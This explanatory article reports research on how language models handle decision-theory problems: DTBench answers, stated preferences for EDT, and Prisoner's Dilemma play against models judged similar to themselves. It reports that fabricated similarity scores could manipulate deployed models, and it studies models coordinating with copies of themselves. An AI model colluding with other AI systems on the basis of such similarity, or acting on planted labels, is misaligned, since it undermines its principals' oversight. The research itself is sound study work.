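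The researchers warn that someone could manipulate deployed models with fabricated scores. A model misled this way may calculate correctly, but it is treating a label as evidence about how the other player will choose.

### Answers to Newcomb-like problems

Researchers can also ask models directly about the decision theories behind such reasoning. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues created a set of questions that do this, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a new problem. Another 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Most of the questions are original, so a model can't answer them by repeating a published answer.

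Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group of questions correctly, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. The best models therefore understand very well what the theories imply in these problems.

On the second group, Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* notes that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The trend doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT, because training data and methods also differ between models. It also doesn't show that the models follow EDT rather than FDT, since the two theories give the same answers in Newcomb's problem and in cases involving twins.

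A stated preference for EDT is compatible with defecting against strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The preference is also self-reported, so it may not predict what the model does when its choice has consequences. Testing this would require comparing each model's answers with its play against opponents of known similarity.

### Whether better self-knowledge pays

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* includes an experiment that comes close to measuring the value of self-knowledge. The researchers gave five models questions from four benchmarks and calculated how often each pair agreed. They also showed each model another's answers and reasoning and asked how similar the two were. The judging model couldn't see its own answers, so it had to rely on some idea of how it would have responded. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the resulting score. Their average payoffs,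 where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation, were as follows:

| Source of the questions | Score calculated from agreement | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb-like problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Personality** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Moral choices** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The largest difference is in the last row. The models often disagreed on the exam questions, and when they learned this, they almost always defected. When they judged their similarity themselves, they greatly overestimated it and earned far more.

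Agreement on difficult exam questions may be a poor guide to whether two models will both cooperate, so the lower score wasn't necessarily the better evidence about the game. The overestimates also helped the players only because both tended to make them.

None of these experiments improves the accuracy of a model's knowledge of its own decision procedure and then measures the effect on its payoffs. Researchers could do this by training some models to predict their own choices, as Binder and colleagues did, and then having them play against the same opponents as models without that training. They would have to check that the training didn't also change how the models play, and separately vary whether the opponents knew about the training.
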